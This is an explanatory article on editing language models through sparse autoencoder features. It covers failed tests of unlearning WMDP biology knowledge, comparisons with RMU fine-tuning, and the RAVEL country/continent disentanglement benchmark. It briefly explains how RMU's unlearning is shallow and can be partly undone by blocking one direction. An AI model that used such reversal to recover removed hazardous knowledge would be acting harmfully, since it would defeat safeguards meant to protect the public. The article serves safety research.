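# What failed unlearning and disentanglement tests mean for controlling language models through interpretable features

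## What editing a model through its features is meant to achieve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to rewrite that activity as a sum of parts called features. People can often name what a feature responds to, such as text about the Golden Gate Bridge or bugs in computer code. From 2023 on, many researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, hoped that they could also use features to control a model. If this worked, turning down the feature for a dangerous subject would make the model lose its knowledge of that subject and nothing else.

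Two tests of editing models through their features had poor results in 2024. The first was on unlearning, which means making a trained model lose chosen knowledge while it keeps the rest. Editing biology features did at least as much collateral damage as an existing method. The second was on disentanglement, the ability to change one attribute in a model's representation without changing another. The features did not separate a city's country from its continent well.

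### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called its activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats this list as a d-dimensional vector. In the two small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, d was 512 and 1,024. Most sparse autoencoder (SAE) edits act on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Activations change with each text, while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

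Reading a model's activations one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Switching it off to suppress Korean would also disturb the other three. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly but not exactly at right angles to the others. This works because only a few concepts are present at any token, so the overlaps between their directions do little harm.

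Superposition remains a hypothesis, and it may not fully explain why single neurons respond to several kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues show that training can favour such neurons even without superposition. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and receives four kinds of input, each followed by a different token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one kind of input and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two.

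An SAE looks for the directions themselves. It has two layers. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and F is the size of the dictionary, the full set of features. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activations:

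loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity and is weighted by λ. The formula assumes that decoder directions have length one. Without a constraint like this, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activation values and lengthening the directions to match.

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and their L0 was below 300. The dictionary behind the main biology results had about 16,000 features and an L0 of about 59.

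After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short label for it. The training loss doesn't measure whether the label fits or what happens when someone changes the feature. Templeton and colleagues call their training objective only a proxy for interpretability. They also thought it quite likely that their dictionaries contained orders of magnitude fewer features than the model has.

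Editing a feature does not change the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, e = x − x̂. In the Sonnet dictionaries, the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to about a third in the error. If some of the model's information about viruses is in e, it remains there after someone switches off every virus feature in the dictionary.

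### What an edit does to the activation

Since x is the reconstruction plus the error, changing feature i from its current value f to a new value v, with everything else held fixed, gives

x′ = x + (v − f) dᵢ

The remaining layers then run on x′ instead of x. Cunningham and colleagues edited with a sum of such terms, one for each chosen feature. Templeton and colleagues swapped in a modified reconstruction and added the old error back, which is an equivalent edit.

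Two settings of v recur. Ablation sets it to zero. Clamping sets it to some other fixed value, and for unlearning this is usually a negative one. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, give numbers for a feature in Gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Feature 9163 responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation, and its highest recorded activation is 10.88. Take a token at that peak and a decoder direction of length one:

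- Ablation moves the activation by (0 − 10.88) = −10.88 along the decoder direction.
- Clamping at −20 moves it by (−20 − 10.88) = −30.88, nearly three times as far.

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, removing what the SAE found. Clamping the activation at −20 gives it a negative value that the encoder could never produce, because its ReLU outputs nothing below zero. On a sample biology question, Farrell and colleagues saw no noticeable effect from ablation, but the model switched to a wrong answer when they clamped at around −20.

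The longer push also affects other features more. There are more feature directions than dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles, and a move along dᵢ shifts the readings of other features. The reading of feature j, before the ReLU, changes by (v − f) times the dot product of wⱼ and dᵢ. If that dot product is 0.1, ablation in the example lowers the reading by about 1.1 and clamping at −20 lowers it by about 3.1, which may be enough to turn off a feature that the edit was not meant to change. Later layers can absorb some of this change, but how much they absorb has to be measured.

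Researchers also differ on where they apply the edit. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature at every token, even where it was inactive. Farrell and colleagues clamped only where the feature was already active, so the edit doesn't affect text that never activates it. Both are forms of steering, which means changing a model's output by adding or altering a direction in its activations while it runs. Steering too strongly breaks the model. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature to around 100 times its normal maximum, they typically got nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

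### The claim of control, and four tests of it

The researchers who proposed editing models through their features were fairly careful in what they claimed. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good set of features would, among other things, let people change the network's behaviour "in predictable ways". Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the 2023 summary for a general audience, called features a targeted way to steer models. Cunningham and colleagues, working separately, hoped for more "transparency and steerability".

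The 2024 results on Sonnet made this look realistic. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a code-error feature high on correct code made the model invent an error message, and clamping it far below zero on faulty code made the model print the result the code would have given without the bug. Templeton and colleagues had identified these features only from the text on which they were active, so the match between label and effect was real evidence. Anthropic's announcement of the paper, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, said it might be possible "to remove certain dangerous subject matter entirely". An undated Anthropic information sheet, *Unlocking AI understanding*, describes the prospect of changing a model's behaviour "in a very precise way" and says interpretability techniques promise an audit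 trail for a model's outputs. Outside readers also took the ambition seriously, and Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) still describe the programme as a claim to understand and control language models.

SAEs were also practical because, unlike other ways of finding a direction, they don't need labelled examples for each concept. Once trained, an SAE supplies millions of directions, some for concepts nobody had thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues compared seven features with directions built from one or a few examples of the same concepts. All seven features steered the model, and two of the example-based directions did. But the researchers had picked those seven features because steering with them worked, and they said the other methods might do as well or better with more examples.

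Their demonstrations were mostly single prompts. To check the claim properly one has to split it, because an edit can succeed in one respect and fail in another:

1. The edit hits its target. The model loses the knowledge, or changes the attribute, that the editor chose.
2. It spares everything else. Any change outside the target is a side effect.
3. Its effects are the ones that the feature's label predicts.
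4. It lasts, including when someone tries to undo it.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the first three on Sonnet, using 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, with mixed results. Steering shifted the targeted scores, and within a moderate range of strengths it did little damage to general ability. Beyond that range, ability dropped sharply. The features' labels did not fully predict steering's effects, because turning up a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias also raised the model's score for age bias.

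Leaving the rest of a model's behaviour intact involves several requirements. In a 2026 paper on steering, Goyal and Daumé distinguish preserving fluency and unrelated abilities from preserving behaviour close to the target, and they treat as a third requirement that this nearby behaviour hold up on unfamiliar kinds of input. When an edit is meant to remove bioweapons knowledge, the hard part is preserving closely related knowledge such as ordinary virology, which a history quiz would not test.

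The edits described so far change activations but not weights, so the knowledge is still in the model, as Farrell and colleagues point out. That may be acceptable when a company runs the model on its own servers and applies the edit every time. It gives no protection once someone else has the weights and can run the model without the edit. A persistent edit, one written into the weights, cannot be left out in this way, though further training may still reverse it.

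### Two question sets and a baseline

The standard measure of the knowledge that unlearning aims to remove is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had experts write multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The published version has 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology. Each has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. The questions avoid the most sensitive material and ask about its precursors, neighbours and components. To check that these questions are a good proxy for the sensitive material, Li and colleagues kept back 122 biology questions that were more sensitive. Their models scored about the same on those as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because building a weapon takes more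 than recalling facts.

Researchers usually check for side effects with MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students gathered the questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pairs the two benchmarks, using WMDP to measure what a model forgot and MMLU to measure what it kept.

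Neither number means much alone, and even the pair needs a baseline, the result of some other method on the same model and the same questions. In unlearning the main rival is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further so that its weights change. Li and colleagues fine-tuned on two collections of text. On the forget set, biology papers in this case, the loss pushed the model's activations away from their usual values. On the retain set, which came from Wikipedia, it held them close to where they had been. They called the first version of this method CUT, and the published paper has a related one, RMU, which Farrell and colleagues later used as their baseline. The first version of the paper gives these scores for Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

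| Method | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 65.5 | 58.5 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 45.2 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| SCRUB | 45.2 | 53.7 |
| CUT | 29.3 | 57.0 |

LLMU, SSD and SCRUB are earlier unlearning methods. SCRUB looks poor next to CUT, although its results might seem fairly good on their own. It lowered the hazardous knowledge score by 20 points and the general knowledge score by 5. CUT also has a flaw that doesn't show up in the MMLU average, which is that the model kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology.

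Nearly every method has an adjustable strength, such as the clamping value for an SAE. Increasing it removes more of the target but also does more damage elsewhere, so a fair test compares side effects at the same level of forgetting.

It also makes sense to compare feature editing with methods other than fine-tuning. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compare SAEs with supervised directions, which they compute from labelled examples as the average activation when an attribute is present minus the overall average. This gives some idea of how much control the model allows, so that researchers can attribute a failed edit to the SAE rather than to the task. Rewriting the prompt takes even less work, and in Anthropic's preliminary comparison it was about as precise as feature steering. Karvonen, Rager and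 colleagues (2025) scored more than 200 SAEs on the eight measures in *SAEBench* and report that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks.

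## Removing biology knowledge with sparse autoencoder features

Fine-tuning can lower a model's score on dangerous biology questions to nearly chance, but the changed weights don't show what the model has lost. Farrell and colleagues wanted an unlearning method that people could inspect. If an edit turned down features with readable labels, its users could be more confident that the knowledge was gone and not just temporarily hidden. The researchers tested this on gemma-2b-it and its successor gemma-2-2b-it, chat models with about two billion parameters each. They used only the biology part of WMDP because the models did worse on the cybersecurity and chemistry questions.

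### Which questions count

gemma-2b-it answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, which is 44%. Some of those answers were probably luck, and an edit can't remove knowledge that the model never had. Farrell and colleagues therefore asked every question 24 times, once for each possible order of the four options, and kept only the questions that the model got right every time. The repetition also exposes a preference for one letter, since a model that always answers "A" is right in exactly 6 of the 24 orders. The filter left 172 questions. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, later applied the same filter to gemma-2-2b-it and had 522 left.

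This is a strict filter. If gemma-2b-it had learned some answers and picked the rest at random, a score of 560 would imply about 322 learned answers. The filter therefore probably removes some questions the model had learned to answer, along with those it got right by chance.

The filter also lets through questions that need little biology. The longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions, and "All of the above" is usually right when it appears. When Farrell and colleagues left out the question and showed only the options, gemma-2b-it chose correctly in all 24 orders of the options for 39 of the 172 questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous text out of training data, reports that three larger models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly from the options alone. When an edit lowers the score on a question like this,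 it may have changed how the model guesses from the options without removing any biology knowledge.

To measure side effects, Farrell and colleagues tested the models on MMLU questions about US history, geography, computer science and human aging. The same 24-order filter left 97 of these questions for gemma-2b-it and 300 for gemma-2-2b-it. They have the same format as the biology questions, so they also show whether an edit has broken the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Farrell and colleagues also measured how much each edit increased the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, on 50,000 tokens of web text from OpenWebText. None of the four MMLU subjects is biology, and damage to harmless biology knowledge would hardly show up in either measure.

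### Choosing the features

For gemma-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues trained their own SAE on web text, at layer 9 of 18. For gemma-2-2b-it, they used a layer 3 SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Each SAE has about 16,000 features. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the base model, before chat training, so the researchers checked whether they would transfer to the chat model. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model, so the SAE fit the chat model almost as well. Both increases are large, which suggests that the features miss a good deal of what either model uses.

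A dictionary of 16,000 features contains many that have something to do with biology. The main method for choosing among them relied on how often they fire:

1. Run the model on a forget set of texts related to bioweapons and a retain set of Wikipedia articles. For each feature, record the share of tokens on which it is active.
2. Discard every feature whose share on the Wikipedia text is above a threshold, for example 1%.
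3. Rank the remaining features by their share on the forget set and take the top ones.

The method needs no labels or test questions. But it selects features that are common in papers on dangerous biology and rare in an encyclopaedia, so it could select a feature for routine laboratory work as easily as one for making a virus more transmissible. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) instead compared papers on dangerous biology with harmless biology papers, as part of a method that clamps features only under certain conditions.

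On gemma-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues also tried choosing features by their estimated effect on the answers. For each question they took the model's raw score for the correct option minus its average score for the wrong ones, and computed the gradient g of this margin with respect to the activation. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the margin fastest. A feature's estimated contribution to the right answer is then

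attributionᵢ = fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its decoder direction. They took the 20 features with the highest attribution, clamped each at −20 and checked whether the answer changed. They then threw out any feature that caused more than a few mistakes on unrelated MMLU questions, and the 3–5% that greatly increased the loss on web text. The features that survived had slightly fewer side effects than those chosen by frequency. The drawback is that this method looks at the test questions, so it may pick features that suit those particular questions. The researchers also ran a version that chose features on one part of the questions and tested them on the rest. They did not settle on a best method.

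### Feature 9163 and a question about bats

Farrell and colleagues began with one feature in gemma-2b-it, the natural-selection feature 9163. It is much more active on the WMDP texts than on web text, where its highest activation is 2.6. They tested it on question 841, which asks why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The correct option, A, is that human activity exerts selective pressure that makes bats more likely to carry resistant bacteria. Option C is that captive bats catch infections more easily because they are less resistant to antibiotics. The feature was active mainly on the words of option A.

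They then clamped the feature at values from 0 down to −200, wherever it was active:

| Clamped value | Model's answer | Loss added on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablation) | A, with over 99% probability | No noticeable change |
| −5 | Almost unchanged | Very small |
| −10 to −15 | A falls and C rises | Very small |
| About −18 to −20 | C, with over 99% probability | Very small |
| Beyond −20 | Roughly constant | Rises by several orders of magnitude, but stays low |

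Accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any value down to −30. Between about −20 and −30, then, the edit changes the answer to this question and does little measurable harm elsewhere. Farrell and colleagues repeated the test with other features, chosen at random from those active on the same question. Some of these didn't change the answer, and the rest changed it with large side effects, whereas the biology features changed it without them.

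The failure of ablation is a reason to doubt this result, which on its own is what people hoped to get from features. Setting the feature to zero did not lower the model's confidence in the right answer, so the information needed for that answer must reach the later layers by some other route, perhaps through other features or through the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The edit began to work only when it pushed hard in the opposite direction, which looks more like interfering with the knowledge than removing it.

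The feature was active mainly on option A, so clamping it mainly altered the model's representation of that option. The model may have switched to C because it could no longer process option A properly, while retaining its knowledge of how antibiotic resistance spreads. An open-ended question would have helped distinguish this from a loss of knowledge.

### A confident wrong answer

The edit was also fairly effective in the other orders of the same question, with the model now answering wrongly in 19 of the 24. Across other features and questions, this number ranged from 2 to 24, so a question that counts as unlearned in one order may not be unlearned in most others.

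The edited model was right in 5 of the 24 orders, close to the 6 or so expected from random guessing. However, its probabilities don't fit random guessing, because in the original order it assigned more than 99% to a wrong answer.

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, offer a way to measure the difference. They hold that a model has unlearned a fact if it is as uncertain about it as a model trained without that fact. On a multiple-choice question, it should give the options almost equal probabilities. They call it obfuscation when a method only moves probability from the right answer to wrong ones. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy:

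H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Entropy (H) is ln 4, or about 1.39, when four options are equally probable, and below 0.07 when one option has more than 99%. On question 841, the model's entropy was below 0.07 both before and after the clamp, because the model went from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in another. Sun and colleagues developed their test for fine-tuned models and facts about people, but the same reasoning applies here.

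Farrell and colleagues noticed that an edit might either destroy the knowledge or replace it with new information. If the knowledge is destroyed, the model should guess, and its answers should change when the options are reordered. If it is replaced, the model should be consistently wrong. They wrote that they weren't sure which was easier to achieve or more desirable. Which is more desirable depends on the purpose. A company that only wants to keep a correct protocol from a would-be attacker may be satisfied with a confident error, but a student who asks the same model about antibiotic resistance would be better off with a model that admits ignorance. A confident error is also weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because a model with all its knowledge intact could produce the same error.

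### How RMU works

Farrell and colleagues judged their side effects against RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Li and colleagues carry out this fine-tuning in four steps:

1. Pick a layer, and draw a random vector u of length one. This vector stays the same throughout training.
2. Give the model a text from the forget set. At every token, measure how far the new activation h′ is from c·u, where c is a large number.
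3. Give the model a text from the retain set. At every token, measure how far h′ is from h, the activation of the original model.
4. Adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, then repeat with new texts.

The loss is the sum of the two squared distances, averaged over tokens:

loss = ‖h′ − c·u‖² on the forget set + α ‖h′ − h‖² on the retain set

The number α sets how much weight the method gives to preserving other knowledge. The direction u has no meaning. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing unusually long activations from the early layers, so the model can no longer follow biology text. In Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. In Yi-34B, a larger open model, biology fell from 75.3% to 30.7% and MMLU from 72.6% to 70.6%. Like CUT, RMU removes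 much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

The Zephyr model edited with RMU often outputs gibberish on dangerous topics. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) asked it which mutation makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, and it wrote "The" a couple of times and then many blank lines. They describe RMU as mostly flooding the residual stream with "junk" in dangerous contexts, and they restored a good part of the lost knowledge by blocking one direction.

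RMU thus also fails to produce clean ignorance, though its errors look different from the clamp's. Dang, Pham and colleagues show mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that pushing activations towards a random target lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. But a model with low confidence can still pick one option more often than the others. After RMU, gemma-2b-it answered "A" on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before.

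### Ten, twenty and fifty features

Each feature covers only a narrow subject, so removing knowledge of a whole field requires changing many features at once. Farrell and colleagues clamped the top 10, 20 or 50 features in gemma-2-2b-it, trying a range of negative values. They also tried multiplying each activation by a negative number, but clamping to a fixed value gave similar unlearning with fewer side effects, especially when several features were changed together. For RMU, they tried three values each of c, α and the layer.

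Clamping features and RMU could each make the model fail a large share of the biology questions it had previously answered correctly. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, and the number of features clamped made no clear difference to that accuracy. On web text, clamping added less loss than RMU, and clamping 10 features worked better by that measure than clamping 20 or 50.

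The reversal probably occurs because the clamp acts only at tokens where a chosen feature is active. Such tokens are rare on ordinary web pages, so the average loss over 50,000 tokens stays low even if the damage at a few of them is severe. In a multiple-choice question, a large edit at a single word may be enough to change the answer. Average loss therefore tends to understate the damage from this kind of edit, and the MMLU result probably deserves more weight.

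Muhamed and colleagues reran the comparison on gemma-2-2b-it, requiring every method to keep at least 99% of the model's MMLU score. The clamping method of Farrell and colleagues reduced accuracy on the filtered biology questions from 100% to 59.2%, and RMU reduced it to 50.0%, both far above the 25% expected from guessing. All of the clamp's MMLU losses were in human aging, the subject closest to biology, while history, geography and computer science stayed at 100%. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the damage to the clamp treating all inputs alike, whether or not they relate to the dangerous subject. Their own conditional version of clamping did better than RMU. Karvonen and colleagues based the unlearning measure in SAEBench on the same test.

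Neither comparison tests knowledge of harmless virology or medicine, so it is still unclear which method does less harm to knowledge of neighbouring biology. RMU is known to preserve such knowledge poorly, and features chosen by comparing bioweapons papers with Wikipedia could well have the same weakness.

### Swapping the decoder directions

The discovery that RMU works largely by adding junk raised the possibility that only the encoder matters in SAE editing. The encoder would recognise biology text, and any large push at that point would confuse the model, whatever the push's direction. The unlearning would then have little to do with what the direction means.

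Farrell and colleagues tested this by separating the encoder from the decoder direction. They kept the original encoders, so the edit happened at the same tokens as before. But whenever a chosen feature was active, they clamped a different, randomly picked feature to a large negative value, which pushed in a direction unrelated to biology.

Replacing the biology directions with random ones in gemma-2-2b-it made unlearning much worse and added more loss on web text, which suggests that the biology directions themselves are partly responsible for the unlearning. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the biology directions.

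The two experiments used different models. One also took 10 features from a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, chosen by frequency, while the other took features from a custom SAE at layer 9, chosen by their effect on answers. Farrell and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time, so any of them could explain the opposite results.

The result in gemma-2b-it also affects how to interpret feature 9163, which comes from that model. The random features that failed on the bat question differed from 9163 both in which text activated them and in which direction they pushed the model's activations, so their failure doesn't show that 9163's direction mattered. The feature may have been good at detecting text about natural selection, and a push in almost any direction might have worked once it did. That would still be useful for blocking a subject, but people usually mean more than that by turning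 down a concept.

### The authors' conclusion and its limits

Farrell and colleagues concluded that 10 to 20 features can unlearn a significant part of the biology questions, but with side effects similar to or larger than those of RMU. They wrote that "a large change needs to be made" to how SAEs are trained or how people intervene with them for SAE unlearning to succeed. In their 2024 workshop abstract, they had said that individual features could unlearn "biology-related knowledge" with minimal side effects. In the current version of the paper, they limit this claim to a subset of the WMDP biology questions and to side effects outside biology, which fits the evidence better.

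Farrell and colleagues suggested three lines of further work. The first was to test whether better or wider SAEs, with more specific features, would help. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, have since found that larger dictionaries make unlearning more selective in the larger of the models they tried, though not in the smallest. The second was to compare features with steering directions built from pairs of biology and non-biology prompts, and the third was to study how clamping a feature affects related features in later layers. Farrell and colleagues also raised the possibility of writing such edits into the weights. CRISP, a later method that combines features with fine-tuning, does this.

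The study tested two models of about two billion parameters, which knew much less of the material than Yi-34B. Features in a larger model might separate dangerous biology from ordinary biology more cleanly, or the knowledge might be spread over more features. The study also tested only biology, so the results may not carry over to subjects such as cybersecurity.

The multiple-choice format is probably the most serious limitation. Someone trying to misuse a model would ask it to explain a procedure, and a test that lists the right answer among its options gives little idea of what the model would write. Farrell and colleagues looked at some free-text completions but reported no scores for them.

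## Changing a city's country without changing its continent

Farrell and colleagues knew which biology answers their model should stop giving, but not what it should answer instead, and nobody has drawn an exact line between dangerous and harmless biology. Facts about cities are easier to test. Paris is in France and in Europe, and a researcher can ask a model about each fact separately. If an edit is meant to change one fact and leave the other alone, that aim determines the right answer to every question.

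Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark on this idea, *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models). It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. A method passes if it finds the part of an activation that holds one of these attributes and none of the others.

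### Swapping part of Paris for part of Tokyo

The test uses an operation called an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of", up to the same layer.
3. Replace the chosen part of the Paris activation with the same part of the Tokyo activation, and let the remaining layers finish.

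If the chosen part holds only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The full set of expected answers is:

| Part taken from Tokyo | Country of Paris | Continent of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | France | Europe |
| Country only | Japan | Europe |
| Continent only | France | Asia |
| Whole activation | Japan | Asia |

The two middle rows describe cities that could not exist, because a city's country largely determines its continent. If later layers worked out the continent from the country, changing the country would change both answers, whichever part was edited. Huang and colleagues therefore warn that two attributes may not be fully separable in a given model, so a perfect score may be impossible for any method.

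An interchange intervention is gentler than the clamping in the biology test because it gives each feature a value that the feature has for a real input. Only the combination of Tokyo's country with Paris's continent is new to the model.

Huang and colleagues score an edit on two counts. Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute on which the answer changes to that of the source city. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of questions about other attributes on which the answer stays as it was. The overall score is their average:

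Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An edit that does nothing gets nearly full marks for Iso and almost none for Cause, so it scores about 50%. A method that scores 50% may therefore have had no effect.

Huang and colleagues ran the test on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, using only entities it could answer questions about reliably. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Wikipedia sentences. Averaged over the five kinds of entity, the SAE scored 48.6% on entities kept out of training, about the same as making no edit. Among cities, swapping the features for "continent" changed the continent in only 15% of cases and left the other attributes unchanged in 83%. Swapping the features for "country" changed the country in 70% of cases but left the other attributes unchanged in only 40%.

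### Learning which features to swap

These poor scores might result from how the features were selected. Huang and colleagues chose SAE features with a linear classifier, which finds features that predict the country. The model may use different features when it answers.

A learned mask chooses features by their effect. In this method, called differential binary masking, every feature has a setting m between 0 and 1, and its value after the swap is

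f = (1 − m) f_base + m f_source

The feature keeps its Paris value when m is 0 and takes its Tokyo value when m is 1. Training adjusts the settings so that the model gives the expected answers, and gradually pushes them toward 0 or 1 so that each feature ends up either swapped or left alone. The same method works on neurons, which in this test are the individual numbers in the activation.

The mask can select any set of features, whatever their labels. If a dictionary contained a set that encoded a city's country but not its continent, training the mask should find it or come close. So a failure here is harder to blame on how the features were selected than in the biology test, where ranking features by frequency could easily have missed better ones.

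### Learning a rotation

No mask over neurons can work if every neuron carries some of both facts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

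and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Take a base input with p = 0 and q = 1, and a source input with both equal to 1. The neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying only p from the source should turn the answer from "false" to "true".

Copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and copying the second gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94. The network still outputs "false" in both cases. But the two neurons are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back gives (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source, and copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

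In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it from labelled swaps. It starts with a random rotation, rotates the base and source activations, swaps some of the coordinates, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the expected answer more likely, and repeats this over many pairs of prompts. The model's own weights stay fixed. The finished edit is

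x′ = x_base + P(x_source − x_base)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the learned subspace, the set of directions whose coordinates DAS swaps.

The original method needs someone to choose the number of coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that choice with a learned mask.

DAS also depends on which examples it learns from. When Huang and colleagues trained it only on questions whose answers should change, the subspace for any city attribute also changed the continent and time zone. Adding questions whose answers should stay the same raised the score across all entity types from 56.5% to 60.1% on unseen entities, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on unseen prompt wordings. But all five supervised methods in the comparison still had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude.

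### Four dictionaries and forty cities

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) applied the test to SAEs that other researchers had published. Geiger had helped develop both DAS and RAVEL. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, answers few geography questions correctly, so Chaudhary and Geiger put five solved examples before each question. They kept only cities with one-token names whose country and continent the model gave correctly. This left 40 cities, enough for 1,600 swaps aimed at the country and 1,600 aimed at the continent. They trained on 70% of the swaps and tested on 20%. The example in their introduction reverses the two continents, but their definition of the expected answers agrees with the table above.

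The four SAEs differed in their training:

- The Bloom SAE, made by Joseph Bloom, uses the standard design.
- OpenAI's SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active features at each token.
- Two SAEs from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, are trained "end to end" (e2e), so that the model's output changes little when the reconstruction replaces the activation. One of them, marked "ds", also has to preserve the activations in later layers.

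Chaudhary and Geiger learned a mask for each SAE and for the neurons. For DAS, they learned the mask and the rotation together. At layer 1 the results were:

| Method | Country edit: country changes (%) | Continent stays (%) | Score | Continent edit: continent changes (%) | Country stays (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 48 | 97 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 49 | 97 | 73 |
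| Apollo SAE, e2e+ds | 86 | 33 | 59 | 32 | 82 | 57 |
| Apollo SAE, e2e | 84 | 24 | 54 | 24 | 81 | 52 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 37 | 52 | 45 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 96 |

At layer 5, the neurons scored 73 and 72 on the two edits, OpenAI's SAE scored 70 on both, and the other SAEs scored between 39 and 64. DAS again scored 94 and 96. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to reach the neuron baseline and that none comes close to DAS.

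### How to score 70 without separating anything

At layer 1, the neuron mask swapped 89% of the neurons for the country edit and 12% for the continent edit. This nearly all-or-nothing pattern suggests that the score of about 70 does not reflect partial success.

Copying the whole activation and doing nothing each earn a respectable score if many pairs of cities share a continent. Suppose 47% of pairs do. For the country edit, copying the whole activation always changes the country correctly and leaves the continent correct in 47% of cases, so it scores (100 + 47)/2, or about 73. For the continent edit, doing nothing always preserves the country, and the continent is already correct in the same 47% of cases, so the score is again about 73.

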